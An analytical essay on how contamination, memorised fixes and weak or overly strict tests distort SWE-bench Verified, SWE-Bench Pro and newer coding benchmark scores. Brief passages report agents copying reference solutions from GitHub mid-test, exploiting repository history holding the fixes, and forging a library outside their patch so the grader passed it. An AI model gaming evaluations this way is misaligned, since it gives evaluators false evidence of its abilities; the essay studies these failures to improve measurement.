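A lead can survive this kind of filtering even if it comes entirely from memory, provided the auditor is unreliable enough. The GitHub user kmdupr33 simulated this in *anthropic-error*. In the simulation, an older model solves 80% of 500 imaginary tasks. A newer model also solves about half of the tasks the older model failed, and each of these extra successes comes with a higher memorisation score. The scores vary widely, so some of the extra successes still don't look memorised.

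Without filtering, the newer model in the simulation leads by about 10 points. Removing every task with a score above 0.5 reduces the lead to about 2.7 points on average, and a strict enough threshold eliminates it. The size of any remaining lead is therefore more informative than its existence. A substantial lead at Anthropic's strictest thresholds is fairly good evidence that copied patches don't explain it, unless the auditor missed much of the copying. It is weaker evidence against subtler help, such as remembering which file to open.

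Some gains are also too large for the flagged tasks to explain fully. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Anthropic's auditor flagged at most 15% of the tasks in each benchmark at its reference threshold. In the worst case, where Mythos Preview solved all of those tasks and Opus 4.6 solved none, Mythos Preview would still lead by about 11 points on the remaining 85%.

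The same argument is inconclusive for a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on Pro, 10.9 points above Opus 4.6. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the Opus 4.7 release has a footnote reading "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in Verified, Pro and Multilingual. If the screen flagged 15% of the Pro tasks again, memorisation could in principle account for the whole improvement, but only if Opus 4.7 solved most of the flagged tasks and Opus 4.6 solved few of them.

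When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave a more general warning, adding an asterisk to the model's score on Pro with the note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Readers who see such a warning know to discount the score, but not by how much. Ganhotra proposes that companies publish a second score whenever part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, along with the results of their checks for leaks.

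## What passing or failing the tests proves

Contamination raises a score by helping a model pass tests it would otherwise fail. The tests can also pass a broken patch or fail a working one.

A test suite makes one kind of error when it passes a wrong fix, which raises the score, and another when it fails a right fix, which lowers it. Suppose a system passes the tests on 380 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but 60 of those patches are wrong, and 40 of the 120 failed patches are right. The system has really fixed

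380 − 60 + 40 = 360

bugs, so its score should be 72% instead of 76%. The published score is only four points too high, although the tests gave the wrong verdict on 100 tasks. Errors that cancel in one system's total may not cancel in another's. A system that writes careless patches gains more from weak tests, and one that writes sound but unusual patches loses more to strict ones.

Better tests for the same tasks would expose test overfitting, but not tailoring or contamination. New tasks don't remove test overfitting, since a wrong patch can pass weak tests even when the bug is new. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live also take their tests from developers' pull requests, so they have the same weakness.

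### Wrong fixes that pass

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own fix, and have no reason to anticipate every mistake in someone else's. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, were among the first to look for the consequences in SWE-bench. They examined 251 patches that SWE-agent with GPT-4 had written and that had passed the tests. For 32.67% of them, the solution already appeared in the issue text or its comments. Another 31.08% were suspect because the tests were too weak to show that they worked. Discarding both groups leaves 91 patches, or 4.0% of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. The paper's abstract gives the same corrected score, but its body also gives 5.49%.

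These two groups are different problems and should not be added together. A patch that follows a solution in the issue is usually correct. In the username issue, for example, Grosse had named the faulty module and suggested the new pattern. Such a task is easier than it looks, but the system has still fixed the bug. Aleithan and colleagues treat the comments as part of the model's input, whereas OpenAI describes the input as only the original issue text and the code. If OpenAI is right, a solution posted in a comment would not have helped the system.

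The corrected score depends on whether tasks with leaked solutions are removed along with those that have faulty patches. On Verified, SWE-agent with GPT-4 passed 112 tasks. The researchers found a leaked solution for 37 of them, an incorrect patch for 14 and an incomplete patch for 11. Removing all 62 lowers the score from 22.4% to 10.0%, but removing only the 25 faulty patches lowers it to 17.4%.

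*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for faulty patches by generating more tests. One example comes from the plotting library seaborn, whose `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. The task was to make the function handle missing data. A patch from an IBM agent removes the missing values from each column separately, then stops with an error if the columns have different lengths. It therefore fails on ten rows with one missing *x* value, because nine *x* values and ten *y* values remain. The patch passed the original test, which has missing values in both columns and doesn't cover this case.

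GPT-4o generates such tests from the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository. It narrows its search from files to functions to lines, much as Agentless does to find a bug, and then writes dozens of versions of the new tests. The software runs them on two copies of the project, one with the gold patch and one with the system's patch. Two correct fixes should give the same results, so any difference is suspicious. Two of the researchers checked the differences by hand, in case a generated test required arbitrary behavior.

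They found inadequate tests for 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified, which makes 36 different tasks because some are in both. For the Lite tasks, systems on the leaderboard had submitted 599 patches that passed the original tests, and 170 of these failed the new ones. For the Verified tasks, 92 of 584 failed.

The grading program also had a fault in how it read test results from a text log. In one Django task, it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Yu and colleagues repaired the log reader and found 64 wrongly passed patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Together, the new tests and the repaired program exposed 345 wrong patches, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. Only the repaired program caught nearly half of those in Verified.

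Correcting these results changed 18 ranks on the Lite leaderboard and 11 on Verified. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had been first on Verified, ahead of a system called devlo, but the two were tied after the correction. Small changes in score were enough to alter the ranks because so many entries were close together. The reported percentages imply about 45 Verified entries, so the average entry lost fewer than four of its 500 tasks, or about 0.8 points.

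*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found a much larger problem. The study added tests for code that the original tests never ran. It also used a model to write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests that reject them. The top 30 Verified entries had 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of those (19.8%) failed the new ones. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

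That is an average of 73 patches per entry, compared with fewer than four in *UTBoost*. Looking for specific mistakes is likely to expose more of them than writing general tests, which probably explains much of the increase. But some of the new tests may require more than the issue does, in which case they would also reject correct patches.

*SWE-Proof* raises the same doubt. Its auditor looks for inputs on which a patch behaves differently from the gold patch, and it rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every Verified test. Some of the rejected patches may still be correct, because two correct fixes can behave differently in unusual cases that the issue doesn't specify. The 26.8% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the share of passing patches that are faulty.

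A patch can also fix the reported bug and break something else. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from the task django-14122. Django lets programmers set a default sort order for a type of record, and the bug was that it also grouped records by the sorting fields. One patch passed the tests for this bug but introduced an error in queries that specify their own sort order. The pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch such errors, but none covered this case.

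### Tests that a system writes for itself

A developer working on a new issue has no hidden tests, so many repair systems write their own tests and use them to choose or improve a patch. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how often a patch passes such tests but is still wrong.

The IBM team used 449 tasks from Verified and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each task, Agentless produced a patch and a separate system, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue. The team counted a patch as overfitted if it passed this generated test but failed the benchmark's own tests. The overfitting rate is the percentage of patches passing the generated test that were overfitted.

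They then tried to repair the patches that failed the generated test. In each round, the model received the test and the error messages and could change either the code or the test. Repair stopped when the patch passed or after 15 rounds.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the benchmark's tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
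| Patches that passed, including repaired ones | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the benchmark's tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

The repaired patches were much less reliable than the original ones. With Claude, the loop produced 22 patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's tests. The other eight passed, for a net gain of five tasks, because one of the eight tasks already had a correct patch and the loop broke correct patches on two others.

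Hiding the test from Claude did not prevent overfitting, because Claude could still keep changing its code until the test passed. When it was told only that its patch had failed, with no test code or other details, 14 repaired patches eventually passed, and eight of them were wrong.

Even a model that has seen the developers' tests for a fix sometimes passes them while breaking other parts of the program. When Ahmed and colleagues showed the models these tests, Claude passed them on 223 tasks, but on 13 of these (5.8%) its patch broke something that had worked before. For GPT-4o the figure was 22 of 194 (11.3%).

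The main experiment shows that passing one set of tests is a weak guarantee of passing another. Its overfitted patches did not inflate any leaderboard score, because they failed the benchmark's tests. The overfitting rates are accurate only if those tests are. If some of the tests reject correct fixes, some of Claude's 50 overfitted patches may have been correct.

### Working code that maintainers would not accept

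A patch can meet every requirement in the issue and still not be ready to use. In 2025, METR tested this on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, neither of which is in SWE-bench. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours.

An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found that none could be merged without substantial further work, including the four that had passed the tests.

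All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses in the code. Only one failed to implement the main functionality correctly, and most of the other faults were ones that the tests they had passed were never meant to detect. METR estimated that making a passing patch acceptable would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

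Four patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards than much other software. But a later study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified itself and found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed its tests. Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote those patches, and the estimate accounts for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

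An agent on SWE-bench gets one chance to submit, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after the maintainers comment on it. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what the agents can do. But the result does mean that a 60% resolve rate doesn't show that maintainers could leave 60% of issues to an agent.

### Right fixes that fail

OpenAI's February 2026 study looked at the opposite error. The company selected the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

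In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring one particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking for functions not mentioned in the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that give a value's type. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` is a string.

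The developers solved this partly by writing a new function, `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention but their test file imports by name. Another programmer could produce a correct diagram by reading the type hints inside an existing function instead. Python would then stop with an error at the import and run none of the tests in that file. Missing results count as failures, so the patch would fail before any test checked the diagram.

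The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds every number *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. For *a* = 17², *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, one answer is 0, since 0⁵ and 17² both leave a remainder of 0. The issue in the task description is that SymPy left this answer out. The developers' pull request also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description contains only the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

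The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited and can't be extended to all of Verified. OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and a faulty test is one of the main reasons a strong model would fail. If none of the other 362 tasks had a fault, the rate for the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody audited those 362 tasks and a model can pass a narrow test by happening to make the same choice as the developers.

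Auditing the rest by hand would be expensive, since *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) puts the cost of human review at about $100 per task. Using a language model is cheaper, but it can miss flaws in the tests. On one Django task, human reviewers objected that a test required a warning's exact wording, which the issue had not specified, but a model without special guidance judged the test adequate.

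In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges and measured how often they were wrong. Each model received the issue and the tests, but not the repository or the gold patch. Aggarwal and Hu asked the models to imagine competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and to decide whether every reasonable correct fix from such developers would pass the fail-to-pass tests. They flagged a task only if both models judged that at least one such fix would fail.

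Aggarwal and Hu checked the judges on tasks whose status was already fairly clear. The judges flagged 100 of 112 tasks that human reviewers had found too strict. They also flagged four of 94 tasks that reviewers had cleared and nearly every leading system had solved. These error rates are low, but borderline tasks would be harder to judge.

The judges flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks, or 23%. One of them, django-16667, concerns a form field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The issue only requires the field to stop crashing, but to pass the test it must also return the text "0-0-0". A fix that returned whatever the user had typed, as the field already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

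The 30 best entries on the leaderboard resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Either strict tests or difficult bugs could produce this gap. It remained above 50 percentage points among tasks with similar difficulty ratings, so differences in rated difficulty alone do not explain it.

Aggarwal and Hu therefore tested whether the failed patches would pass less strict tests. From the top 30 entries, they collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the tests to remove requirements that the issue did not specify. Each rewritten test had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the gold patch and other patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 patches, 61% passed the rewritten tests.

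Loosening any test lets more patches pass, whether or not the test was too strict. As a control, the researchers made the model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the patches and found that those for four of the five tasks fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

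Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each of the 30 entries, with a median of 45, or 9 points, and would change the rank of 28 entries by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu point out that these are upper limits. If loosening a sound test lets through 29% of failed patches, up to about half the gain could come from tests that had become too weak. The model that rewrote the tests was also one of the two judges, so the rewritten tests are not an independent check of its verdicts.

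*SWE-ABS* also studied the top 30 entries on Verified, and its stronger tests took away an average of 73 tasks per entry, or almost 15 points. Looser tests restored about 9 points. If both estimates were exact, the average score would be about 6 points too high. Both estimates are probably too high, so the net figure is very uncertain, and the average score could even be too low. It is clearer that correcting only one kind of error gives a misleading score.

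OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement for Verified, were also broken.

### When a strict test rewards memory

Strict tests lower the scores of most models, but they have less effect on a model that remembers the original fix. A model that has seen Pylint's later code may give its new function the name the test requires, `get_annotation`, and pass. Another model with the same programming skill may choose a different name and fail. Their different results then reflect exposure to the fix rather than skill. GPT-5.2's recall of Django's `edit_only` parameter gave it the same kind of advantage. OpenAI also reports that models that saw the tasks in training were more likely to pass underspecified tests.

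Contamination can inflate a score more when the tests are bad. A capable model gains little from memorising the fix for an easy bug if the tests are fair, since it could have repaired the bug anyway. But if a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, even a skilled model may pass only if it remembers the fix. OpenAI found 49 tasks in Verified with tests that were too narrow. If a model would fail all of these without memorised details, but recalled the details it needed for half of them, its score would rise by about five points even though it was no better at repairing code.

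*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested how much such details help, using 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks in which the fix and its tests share names that appear nowhere in the old code. Three models attempted the tasks with only the original description, then with the names added, and then with each name's location and each function's parameters as well.

| Tasks resolved, out of 68 | Description only | Names added | Names, locations and parameters added |
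|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | 37 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

All three models did much better with the full details, which describe how the tests call the new code but not how the code should work. GPT-5.6 Luna gained nothing from the names alone, perhaps because a function with the right name still fails if it expects different parameters. The size of the benefit depends on the tasks, since the same details made little difference on three other sets of Python tasks. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so small differences are weak evidence.

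The study supplied the details openly, so it measures what a model could gain from remembering them, not what models actually remember. Recent scores suggest that leading models obtain such details somehow. OpenAI described its 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Claude Opus 5 has a reported score of 96.0% on Verified. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 20, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82.

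Aggarwal and Hu write that a model could pass such a test by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the repository, or recalling it from training. Guessing may work more often than it seems. Of the tasks that human reviewers had considered fair, the judges flagged four because the tests required details such as an exact error message or a fixed list order. Nearly all the leading systems passed them anyway. Systems that follow a project's conventions may often make the same choice as its developers, and OpenAI's reviewers may have been too quick to call some tasks impossible.

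Recall is a better explanation when a detail is arbitrary. A programmer following convention might choose the name `get_annotation`, but would be much less likely to produce "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for these details with and without access to the repository, and comparing models released at different times. If a newer model could supply a detail given only the issue, and older models could not, it probably learned the detail in training. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on Verified's strict tests.

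A system can also find the answer while it is working, even if the model never saw it in training. In METR's review of 18 tasks, the agent sometimes found the developers' pull request on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. Feedbagel's *SWE Bench Verified Evaluation Loopholes Allow Agents to Access Future Repository State* reports that some environments for running Verified exposed later versions of the code, including the fixes, to agents that searched the project's history. A patch copied this way may be correct, so stronger tests would not reveal the copying, but a record of the agent's commands could.

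## Replacement benchmarks and what they show about ability

One remedy for contaminated tasks and faulty tests is to write a new benchmark and score every model again. If a model resolves 70% of Verified and 23% of the new tasks, the 23% reflects its true ability only if three conditions hold. The tasks must be unseen, meaning that the model neither trained on the fixes nor can look them up while it works. The grading must be right. The tasks must also represent the work the reader cares about, because a score on unusually hard tasks may reveal little about ordinary repairs, even if the tasks are unseen and fairly graded.

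SWE-Bench Pro, the best-known replacement, ran into trouble with all three.

### The design of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and colleagues built SWE-bench Pro at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, and released it in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks in three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source of the code | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open source, copyleft licence | Tasks and scores |
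| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Open source, copyleft licence | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from startups | Scores |

A copyleft licence such as the GPL lets anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The startups' code is better protected because it isn't on the public web. The held-out set is meant to reveal overfitting, because a system tuned on the public tasks should do worse on similar tasks from other projects. But Scale AI does not intend to publish scores for it on the public leaderboards, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

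The tasks are also much larger than Verified's. Their gold patches change an average of 107 lines across four files, and always at least ten lines, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. Staff rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements so that the tests would not depend on unstated details. The description also gives the names and parameters of any new functions that the tests call.

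### Why the first scores were so low

The original headline result on SWE-bench Pro was 23.3%, for GPT-5, when the leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination may have caused part of that difference, but Pro's tasks also need larger fixes and cover four programming languages.

Scores also depended heavily on the limits set for each run. When Scale AI raised the cap from 50 turns to 250 and removed the $2 cost limit, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort rose from 25.9% to 41.8% on the public set and Claude Sonnet 4 from 17.6% to 42.7%, according to Deng and colleagues' leaderboard. Sonnet 4 had the same training data in both runs, so contamination can't explain its 25-point rise. Its 17.6% score mostly reflected the tighter limits rather than its uncontaminated ability.

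The commercial set allows a closer comparison because it uses the same collection method and changes only the code, which the models can't have seen. These early scores apparently all come from runs with the tighter limits.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% |
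| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

All five models did worse on the private code, as one would expect if exposure to the public projects had helped them. But the startups' code may also be harder to work on, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks to check. The results suggest a modest effect of exposure, certainly much smaller than the current leaderboards imply. Sonnet 4 is listed there with 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial one, but only the public score seems to come from the run with the larger budget.

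### Whether the fixes were really out of reach

A licence that may discourage companies from training on a project doesn't stop copies of its code from spreading. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, found text from 234 of Pro's 731 public fixes (32%) in repositories other than the original. For 148 tasks, the hidden tests' code was visible in the original pull request.

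These figures measure availability and don't show whether a model trained on the material. The audit had no dates for the copies, so some may have appeared after a given model's training cutoff. Some may also be part of other people's benchmark software. A stricter check for exact overlap with an index of text resembling training data matched only 12 tasks. The audit also lists 76 source repositories as probably included in The Stack v2, the public code collection, but Pro's public set has only 11 repositories, so the 76 must count something else.

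There is direct evidence that models know some of Pro's fixes, but less than for Verified. OpenAI questioned models about the tasks and found recall rarer on Pro than on Verified, and Anthropic's auditor flagged at most 15% of Pro's tasks as possibly memorised. The licences may have reduced memorisation, or Pro's fixes may just be longer and harder to reproduce.

Models could also look up the answers during the test, which no choice of licence prevents. Dan and colleagues, who later repaired Pro for Scale AI, report that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 account for almost 16 points on the public set. The model apparently copied many fixes that it could have written itself, so measuring how much copying inflates the score requires blocking the source and running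 the model again.

Pro's software environments also contained the projects' full history, including the commits with the fixes. In March 2026 a user of mini-SWE-agent reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21 of 100 Pro tasks. mini-SWE-agent's maintainers blocked this access within a week. Scale AI's leaderboard marks its top five entries as mini-SWE-agent runs but doesn't give the version, so outsiders can't tell whether those models had access to the fixes.

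### OpenAI's two withdrawals

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI decided to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected models' exposure to the tasks. It recommended the public set of SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed, though it acknowledged that Pro was imperfect. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also adopted Pro for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the dashboard uses one simple scaffold for every model.

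Objections came the next day in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested change. In one task from NodeBB, forum software, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had the opposite fault, because its tests would reject a correct solution. The developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests required that behavior. Another reader commented later that a check of the entire set had found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

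The best result on the public set still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. The rise overstates how much the models improved, because the 23.3% came from a run limited to 50 turns. A larger turn budget alone raised GPT-5's score by 16 points.

OpenAI had audited Pro by then. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two groups then reviewed these tasks separately:

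- AI agents based on OpenAI's Codex could run the tests and search the repository, which helped them to tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer. A researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
- Five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

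OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, in which the task description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

The estimate is more representative than OpenAI's figure for Verified, which covered only tasks that a strong model had failed. It may still be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts and so was less likely to detect tests that accept wrong solutions. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the set, while the agents did so in 4.1%, which suggests that these faults are easy to overlook.

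OpenAI had something to gain from both withdrawals. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raised the possibility that a contaminated benchmark makes a company's rivals look better than they are. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the July announcement came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model's reported score on Pro is 64.6%, well below the 80.0% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the LessWrong audit had found similar faults months earlier, and Scale AI's own repairs soon confirmed the extent of the problem.

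### What happened when Scale AI repaired the tasks

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in September 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults that AI auditors had flagged. The team kept a correction to a task's instructions only if an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution could use the new text to write a solution that passed the hidden tests. The team did not rewrite tests to fit the instructions, and usually dropped a task if its tests were at fault.

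Those 480 tasks are two thirds of the set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures count different things. In 247 of them, the main fault was in the grading software or the environment, such as a program that ran out of memory while running unrelated tests. Another 21 had no clear fault. The remaining 212 had flawed tests or instructions. They make up 29% of the original set, which is very close to OpenAI's estimate.

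Most systems did far better on the repaired tasks. Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5%. Some of Sol's 31-point gain over its reported score on the original may come from a different scaffold or the removal of bad tasks, but the repairs themselves clearly made a difference. Dan and colleagues looked closely at 27 tasks with corrected instructions and found 18 that no system they tried had solved in the original version. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. In one task, the hidden test required an application to appear as "Sample", but the original instructions led systems to write "Sample.app".

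The V2 protocol also blocks all network access except to the model, removes the fixes from the project history and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. The fresh copy matters because some agents that couldn't download a software library had forged one outside their patch, and the old grader accepted it.

V2 therefore has much better grading and blocks retrieval, but models may still have seen the tasks in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes were public before the companies trained these models. After the repairs, Opus 5 failed only four tasks, so V2 can't rank the strongest systems. Pro's faults and limits explain much of why scores were low in 2025, when it looked like a demanding test.

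### Detailed instructions and realistic requests

Making the grading fair can make the tasks less realistic. Without the added requirements and function names, GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject reasonable solutions when the instructions allow more than one. The added details prevent this by specifying which solution to choose, which an ordinary developer's request wouldn't do.

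One of Pro's tasks is to add Google Books as a source of information in Open Library. The instructions run to 6,008 characters, name the files to change, and describe six functions and classes in advance. *Senior SWE-Bench*, a June 2026 benchmark from Snorkel AI, compares them with a realistic 639-character message that names no code. The longer version already contains much of the design work that a senior engineer would do.

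Snorkel AI, a data company, tries to avoid this trade-off by having an agent write tests adapted to each submitted solution. Solutions must also meet quality standards, such as avoiding bloat and following the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4.8 led Snorkel's leaderboard with 24.0%. This score isn't comparable to a resolve rate, because a patch that works perfectly can still fail the quality standards. The low score still suggests that heavily specified tasks don't measure some abilities that matter to people who delegate larger pieces of work.

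### Newly written tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE

Asking engineers to write new tasks avoids relying on old ones that models may have seen. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* with engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists. Seventeen engineers wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, which cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. Each engineer worked in code they knew well and could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public. The median request is 148 words long and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

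Vrdoljak and colleagues published 24 tasks and withheld 76. They also compared all 100 with about 500,000 tasks from public benchmarks and found no duplicates. The projects are public, so models may know the code well, but the requested changes existed nowhere before the engineers wrote them. This probably protects against remembered fixes better than the other benchmarks described here do. The protection isn't permanent, because testing a company's model means sending that company the withheld requests.

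Each task has its own list of weighted checks, and a partial solution earns partial credit. If a solution misses something essential, its score can't exceed a fixed cap. On 14 tasks, breaking certain rules, such as a ban on changing the project's own tests, reduces the score to zero. Every grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code none. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution.

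Seven models attempted each task five times in October 2026.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

The 67.3% is an average of partial marks. The figure closest to a resolve rate is the 26.6% of runs that passed every check. Neither is an estimate of how often Opus 5.5 succeeds at programming in general, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final tasks for being difficult for current models. Keeping easier tasks would have raised every score without any change in the models' ability. The selection may also affect the ranking, because task authors tried their tasks on Claude Opus 5 while building them. If its failures influenced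 which tasks were chosen, the set could be slightly biased against the closely related Opus 5.5.

A rule about unfinished runs works in the other direction. Vrdoljak and colleagues replaced any run that reached the limit on steps or output, instead of scoring the unfinished work. This happened to 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they mention none for GPT-6 Astra. If the 27 runs had counted as zeros alongside Opus 5.5's 500 scored runs, its average would have been about

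67.3 × 500 / 527 ≈ 63.9%,

which is practically the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Unfinished work would probably have earned some credit, so this is the worst case. The two models' scores were already too close to separate statistically, and a user with a limited budget has even less reason to prefer the leader.

### Whether rankings survive when levels change

A benchmark whose scores are too high or too low could still rank models correctly. If so, someone choosing between two models could ignore most of the problems above.

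The website llm-stats has collected companies' own scores on both Verified and the original Pro for ten leading models, which allows a simple check. The coding-tool company Morph shows these data on a page beside the official Pro results.

| Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% |
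| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Max | 80.6% | 55.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 80.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 80.4% | 60.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 58.6% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. For these ten models, the correlation between Verified and Pro is 0.80. The top five models keep exactly the same order, but among the bottom five the correlation is −0.67, so their order on Verified did not help predict their order on Pro. Those five models are within 0.4 points of one another on Verified, a difference of two tasks, but span 6.4 points on Pro.

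Even the upper half is less informative than it looks. All five models come from Anthropic, which probably tested them in similar ways, and a company's newer or larger models tend to be better at everything. The two benchmarks could also agree because models that remember public fixes score higher on both.

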